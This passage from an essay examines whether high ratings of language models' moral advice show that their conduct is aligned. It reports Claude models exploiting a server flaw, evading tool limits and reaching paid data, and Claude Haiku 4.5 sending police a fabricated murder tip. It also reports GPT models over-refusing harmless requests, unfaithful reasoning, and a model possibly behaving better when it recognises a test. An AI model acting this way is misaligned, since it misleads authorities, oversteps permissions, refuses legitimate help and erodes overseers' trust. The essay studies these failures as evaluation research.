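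Their finding about choices bears more directly on alignment. Each reply contained a choice and a justification, and the two usually matched (Cramér's V was 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). But GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often gave lofty justifications for choices typical of stage 3 or 4. They did this without pressure from users, so the failure is different from sycophancy.

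### The trouble with imitation

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that imitation is the wrong basis for evaluating a machine's morality. A machine could pass the test by deceiving the judges, by giving acceptable answers for poor reasons, or by behaving no better than a person when it was capable of more. The comparative moral Turing test partly addresses the last objection, because a machine can score above the human, but it doesn't address deception or poor reasons.

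Arnold and Scheutz propose *verification* instead. Designers would build a system that represents its norms explicitly and makes its decisions in a way other people can inspect, so that they can reliably tell how it will act. This is a good standard, and a sensible one for a robot whose rules were written by engineers, but nobody can yet fully apply it to a chatbot. Nobody writes a language model's rules this way, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training. The closest thing it has to an open decision process is the reasoning it writes out, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites studies in which such reasoning did not reflect how the model had reached its answer, including for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

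According to *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test*, Arnold and Scheutz also hold that morality requires autonomy, so a moral Turing test can't strictly verify that a machine is moral. This matters for deciding whether a machine deserves praise or blame. But someone deciding whether to let a model handle their email needs to know how it will behave, and a machine could behave well without being autonomous in the philosophical sense.

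Aharoni and colleagues' comparison with psychopaths is also about conduct. GPT-4 distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of custom, as people usually do, but criminal psychopaths can do this too. A person can know that robbery is wrong in a way that wearing a T-shirt to a funeral isn't, and rob people anyway. The argument requires only that someone can give the right answer without being motivated by it, so it doesn't depend on whether raters found GPT-4 cold, which the compassion ratings left unclear.

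With most people, good advice is a fair sign of good character, because the same upbringing shapes what they say and what they do. Aharoni and colleagues point out that a language model works very differently from a human mind, and they expect it to behave differently in other circumstances. So we can't assume that a model that gives good advice will also behave well.

### Right answers for the right reasons

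A 2026 *Nature* paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities examines how to test whether a model gives good moral answers for good reasons. *Moral performance* means producing morally appropriate answers. *Moral competence* means producing them based on the considerations that make them appropriate. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that researchers who credit models with moral expertise are assuming "more than plausible-sounding advice".

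The paper gives three reasons why current tests can't establish competence:

- *Familiar questions.* Models have read most published moral test questions, along with what people wrote about them. The researchers want new questions designed to defeat guessing. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and very tangled family relationships. A model that matched such a case to familiar taboos might condemn it for a reason that doesn't apply.
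- *Brittleness.* Small changes in format can change the answer. In one case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or pick from a list.
- *Context.* Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you do it on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model has to respond to the first kind of fact and ignore the second.

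The researchers recommend varying both kinds of fact within each test question. The invented figures in the table show what this could reveal about two models that raters like equally.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters accept its verdict on the original dilemma | 90% | 90% |
| It changes its verdict when a decisive fact changes | 85% | 40% |
| It changes its verdict when only an irrelevant detail changes | 5% | 35% |

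Blind raters would score the two models equally. But model B changes its answer about as often for no reason as for a good reason, so its 90% score probably comes from familiarity with similar dilemmas, and it is much more likely to go wrong on an unusual one.

Researchers have tested current models mostly on the last row, as Lazar and his team did by adding irrelevant details to cases. A model also has to change its answer when a relevant detail changes. Older models failed to do this when asked about rightfully and wrongfully convicted prisoners.

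May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be. However, May also says the tests that would settle the question don't exist yet, so this doubt is as hard to confirm as the claims of expertise.

### A false tip to the police

A model that judges written dilemmas well may still behave badly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models' actions on real websites and servers during tests and the company's own work. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.

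Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports the best-documented case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In July 2026 it reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a police tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the page contained no description. Police said the tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

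Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The tip therefore looks more like terrible judgement than disobedience. The paid data is the clearer example of a model overriding a restriction, but Anthropic gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems involved. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier. These examples don't show how often Claude behaves like this.

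Any current chatbot would almost certainly advise against inventing a witness statement about a murder. But a person who asks for advice has already noticed a moral question, whereas Haiku 4.5 had a task to finish and no prompt alerting it to one. It may not have recognised that a detective could read the form, or it may have recognised this and carried on. Raters can't detect either failing, because they see dilemmas that someone has already identified. Snoswell and colleagues found the same limitation in nearly all the tests of models' ethics that they reviewed.

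Lazar distinguishes the analytical ability to recognise and understand reasons from the practical disposition to act on them. Either can exist without the other. Some people reason badly about ethics but reliably do the right thing, and few people who want to behave better start with advanced study of moral philosophy.

Models can also be too strict. Lazar's team collected requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would harm nobody. The team also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Lazar attributes this to their training, not a lack of ability. If that is right, a model could explain convincingly why a rule is unjust and still refuse to help someone the rule hurts.

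### Familiar dilemmas and unfamiliar jobs

A model needs coherent values to behave well in new situations, and Lazar's team has tried to measure whether models have them. The team wrote 100 "ladders", each a series of seven statements in which one important feature grows steadily stronger. The models put the statements in the expected order about 97% of the time. The team then paired every statement on a ladder with 30 unrelated statements and had each model choose between them repeatedly. A model with coherent values should choose a statement higher on the ladder at least as often as a lower one.

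The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a model that had not yet had its final training scored 10%. Models were more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training, but the team has not yet tested its explanation for this pattern. Lazar warns that these forced choices don't predict what a model would do in practice.

If the pattern is real, high ratings for moral advice are weaker evidence that a model will act well. The dilemmas in rating studies are mostly about families, friends and colleagues. People often bring these problems to chatbots, so developers have had good reason to train models on them, and a model's values are probably most settled there. An agent running software on somebody else's server meets situations that advice columns don't cover.

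### Whose judgement would count as good?

Even a model that always acted on its moral judgement would be aligned only if that judgement were good, and people disagree about what good judgement is. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines three ways of giving models values: collecting moral judgements from a crowd, training on human feedback, and *constitutional AI*, in which a model learns by checking its own answers against written principles.

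Someone who disagrees with a system's verdict might still have good reason to accept it. They might have evidence that the system is more likely to be right than they are, which is why patients defer to surgeons. Or the verdict might come from a fair procedure, which is why the losers accept an election result. Schuster and Kilov argue that none of the three methods provides either kind of reason on questions where reasonable people disagree.

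Training on experts' judgements doesn't solve the problem, because there is no agreed way to identify the experts. Dermatologists who disagree about a mole can send it for a biopsy, but ethicists have no comparable test. MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements, needed a single definitive answer to each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could at best predict what one ethicist would say.

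Ratings have the same two gaps, because paid raters have no special claim to be right about a contested dilemma and nobody appointed them to settle it for others. Schuster and Kilov are mainly worried about systems that make decisions for people, such as self-driving cars that always protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Advice is less troubling because the user can ignore it, but a single model advises many people. If it leans slightly towards reporting colleagues, it will push thousands of decisions the same way, whereas the leanings of thousands of human advisers would partly cancel out.

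Lazar proposes that a model's answer should be *reasonable*, meaning well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, rather than match one right verdict. A model could then be aligned without copying a single expert, and two models could give opposite advice and both pass. When raters choose between two reasonable answers, their preference may reflect taste more than a difference in judgement. The Google DeepMind paper adds that the acceptable range varies between cultures, and suggests an international effort to develop tests for each culture.

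Disagreement is a smaller obstacle for much of what people want from an aligned model. Sending the police an invented memory of a murder scene isn't acceptable under any reasonable moral outlook, and few people would defend a model that bypassed a website's payment system without permission. Ratings can't settle contested dilemmas, but developers can call this conduct wrong without settling them.

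### What a high rating can add

For a chatbot that only talks, giving advice is part of its conduct. A reply that persuades someone to report a colleague affects that colleague, just as an action would. Independent judges' finding that a model's advice is sound is therefore direct evidence about this part of its behaviour. But it is a fairly small part, since requests for personal guidance made up only 6% of the conversations with Claude that its developer sampled. A model can also mislead people when summarising a contract or explaining a test result.

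Lazar argues that moral understanding matters well beyond advice. Capable agents will meet far more situations than any list of rules can cover, so something has to interpret the rules. Developers could leave this to external safeguards, such as programs that screen a model's actions, but those programs would need moral judgement too. A model that gives poor advice on clear cases is therefore poorly suited to unsupervised work, and a low rating from careful judges should count heavily against it. Lazar admits that studying models' moral understanding might not improve their conduct.

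Constitutional AI is one way that good moral judgement could improve a model's conduct, because the model's judgements of its own answers help to shape how it behaves. Lazar suspects that this approach helped to make Claude a trustworthy programming agent. But Anthropic's report describes bad conduct by Claude, so good judgement has not been enough to prevent it.

How much evidence a high rating provides therefore depends on what the model will be used for. If a company wants a chatbot to answer letters about family quarrels, blind ratings by ethicists and disinterested readers are a substantial part of the evidence it needs. If the model will have access to the company's servers, such ratings are a very small part, and the company needs records of what the model does when following a rule would keep it from finishing a task.

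Researchers could measure how well a model's advice predicts its conduct by giving it each situation twice. They would first ask it for advice, for example on whether to submit an invented sighting through a tip form. They would then put it in the same situation on a simulated website and give it a task that the wrong act would help it complete. Suppose a model advises against the wrong act in 196 of 200 situations but commits it in 30. Raters who saw only its advice would think it nearly faultless, although it misbehaved in 15% of the situations.

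Repeating this with many models would show whether the models with the highest-rated advice misbehave least. If they do, ratings should count for more as evidence of alignment. The main difficulty is that a model might recognise the simulation and behave better than it would on a real website.
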